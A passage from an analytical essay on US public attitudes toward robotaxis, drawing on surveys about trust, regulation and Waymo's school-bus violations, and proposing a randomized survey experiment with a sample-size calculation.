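A ninefold difference is large, so rides probably have some effect, but the difference clearly also reflects who chooses to ride. Batur and Pendyala found that 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden in an automated vehicle, compared with 3.1% of those with some college education or an associate degree. People with graduate degrees were also about three times as likely to feel comfortable around the cars as people who had not gone beyond high school. Researchers could separate the effect of the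 ride from differences in who takes one by offering free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and then surveying both halves.

Even if rides persuade people, they are poor evidence of safety. At the human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a five-mile trip has about a 1 in 53,000 chance of an injury crash. A car ten times as dangerous would still complete more than 99.9% of such trips without one. A few rides can show a passenger whether the car brakes smoothly and waits for pedestrians, but not whether it crashes less often than a human driver.

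People who live where Waymo operates are more favourable towards robotaxis. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports a survey of more than 3,000 consumers in which 52% of those in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. About 30% of parents in the service areas would let their children ride in one, compared with 12% of other parents. However, Waymo did not choose its cities at random, and people in San Francisco or Austin may have been keener on new technology before its cars arrived.

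The SAVE-US poll in Texas has the same problem, but its result is still striking. Austin has the best-documented record of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, yet 36% of people there considered driverless cars safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. Perhaps everyday contact with the cars affected opinion more than the violations did. The poll can't rule out that even more people in Austin would have considered the cars safe without the violations.

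Research links trust in self-driving cars to more than information. Washington State University's *Trust, more than knowledge, critical for acceptance of fully autonomous vehicles* describes a survey of 323 US adults in which people who knew more about the vehicles saw them as less risky only if they also trusted them. Robotaxi users in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) connected their trust with their own rides, the absence of news about accidents and confidence in government oversight. Neither study can show whether trust came first, because someone who already trusts the cars may take more rides and pay less attention to bad news.

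### What people ask for

In surveys, large majorities want more control over the companies. In YouGov's May 2026 survey, 71% wanted driverless cars to be more regulated and 6% wanted less regulation. In the SAVE-US poll, 80% to 83% of people in the three Texan cities wanted companies to report all collisions to the government, and 72% to 79% wanted mandatory fines when the technology malfunctions. The poll's sponsor is a campaign group, and few people would oppose reporting collisions, so the exact figures deserve some caution. YouGov has no such stake, and it also found a large majority in favor of more regulation.

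Companies already have to report many collisions to NHTSA, so either people don't know this or they want the rules to go further. Malfunctions were the most common worry in the AAA Foundation's survey, and someone who wants to know about them would need broader reports that include failures without a collision, such as passing a stopped school bus.

Among other things, people want a say in the decision. Batur and Pendyala found that 74% of Americans think communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. In California, however, state agencies decide where robotaxis may operate. The same share of Americans wanted to be able to take control of the vehicle if something went wrong, which robotaxi passengers cannot do. In *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*, Wilson (2026) reports that people there would accept Waymo's tests only with a human driver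 behind the wheel. A driver would protect the public during the tests, but the tests would not show how the cars perform without one.

The public's wish for proof is clearest with Tesla. In the SAVE-US poll, majorities ranging from 60% in Dallas to 73% in Austin thought Tesla should lose its authorisation to run robotaxis until it could show that they were safe. According to FOX 4, Texas currently lets a company vouch for itself with a written statement that its vehicles can obey traffic law, among other requirements. People who want more regulation would presumably prefer an outside check, although none of these polls asked them to choose between that and a company's own statement.

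The polls also did not ask what would convince people that a company had fixed a known fault. That question matters for Waymo because incidents continued after its first fixes for both school buses and closed freeway lanes. A record of encounters since the latest update would be more informative than another announcement. By the same reasoning as for deaths, if Waymo's cars met 3,000 stopped school buses in a row without a violation, that would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about one in 1,000. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so it could gather that much evidence in about two weeks and let an auditor check it.

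Some people already rely on the cars to follow the rules. About one in four people in Batur and Pendyala's survey would cross more readily in front of a self-driving car than a human driver, because they trusted the car's programming to make it stop for them. A low injury rate supports that trust in general, but a car that drives past a stopped school bus breaks a rule these people expect it to follow.

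People who ask for evidence may not be persuaded by it. Those who want every collision reported may never read the reports, and might feel reassured because a regulator reads them. Others might read the reports and become more worried. Only an experiment can show which kinds of evidence change people's minds.

### How to test totals against patterns

No published experiment seems to have shown people a fleet's crash statistics and a recurring failure, separately and together. A simple experiment could do this by dividing people at random into four groups. One group would read that a fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Another would read that the fleet's cars passed 24 stopped school buses in one city, some of them after a software fix. A third would read both facts, and a fourth would read neither. Everyone would then say whether they would allow the fleet in their own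 city.

The results would fit a short equation:

support = *a* + *bT* + *cP* + *dTP*

*T* is 1 for people who read the crash total and 0 for everyone else, and *P* is 1 for people who read about the pattern of failures and 0 for everyone else. *a* is the level of support among people who read neither, *b* is the effect of reading only the total, and *c* is the effect of reading only about the pattern. The last term, *d*, shows whether reading one fact changes the effect of the other.

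Suppose support is 31% among people given no information, 45% among those who read only the total and 20% among those who read only the pattern. Then *b* is 14 points and *c* is −11. If support is 25% among those who read both, *d* is −9 and knowing both facts leaves people less favourable than knowing neither, which would confirm Koopman's prediction. If it is 40%, *d* is 6 and the total has outweighed the pattern.

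Two more groups could read about a single school-bus violation, one with the crash total and one without it. Comparing them with the other groups would show whether repeated failures have a different effect from a single one. Avetisyan and colleagues tested only one failure, so their experiment cannot show this.

The experiment would need far more people than theirs. An 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference in support between two groups requires about 720 people in each. Detecting a *d* of 7 points requires about twice as many per group, because *d* is calculated from four groups, so an experiment with six groups would need about 8,600 people. Batur and Pendyala's survey was almost that large.

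The researchers should repeat the questions a few weeks later, because the information in the 2025 experiment had lost most of its effect by the end of the session. They could also tell some people that the company says it has fixed the fault, and others that an independent auditor has checked thousands of encounters since the fix. Another version could include how often human drivers pass the same buses. Showing real footage would make the test more realistic, because people usually learn about failures from videos and about crash rates from numbers.

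An experiment's result could depend on which question people are asked. People might be willing to ride in the cars, or to allow them in the city, and still want them kept away from school buses until the fault is fixed. If an experiment measured only general support, these people would appear unmoved by the pattern of failures, even though they wanted a limited restriction like the one California imposed on freeways.
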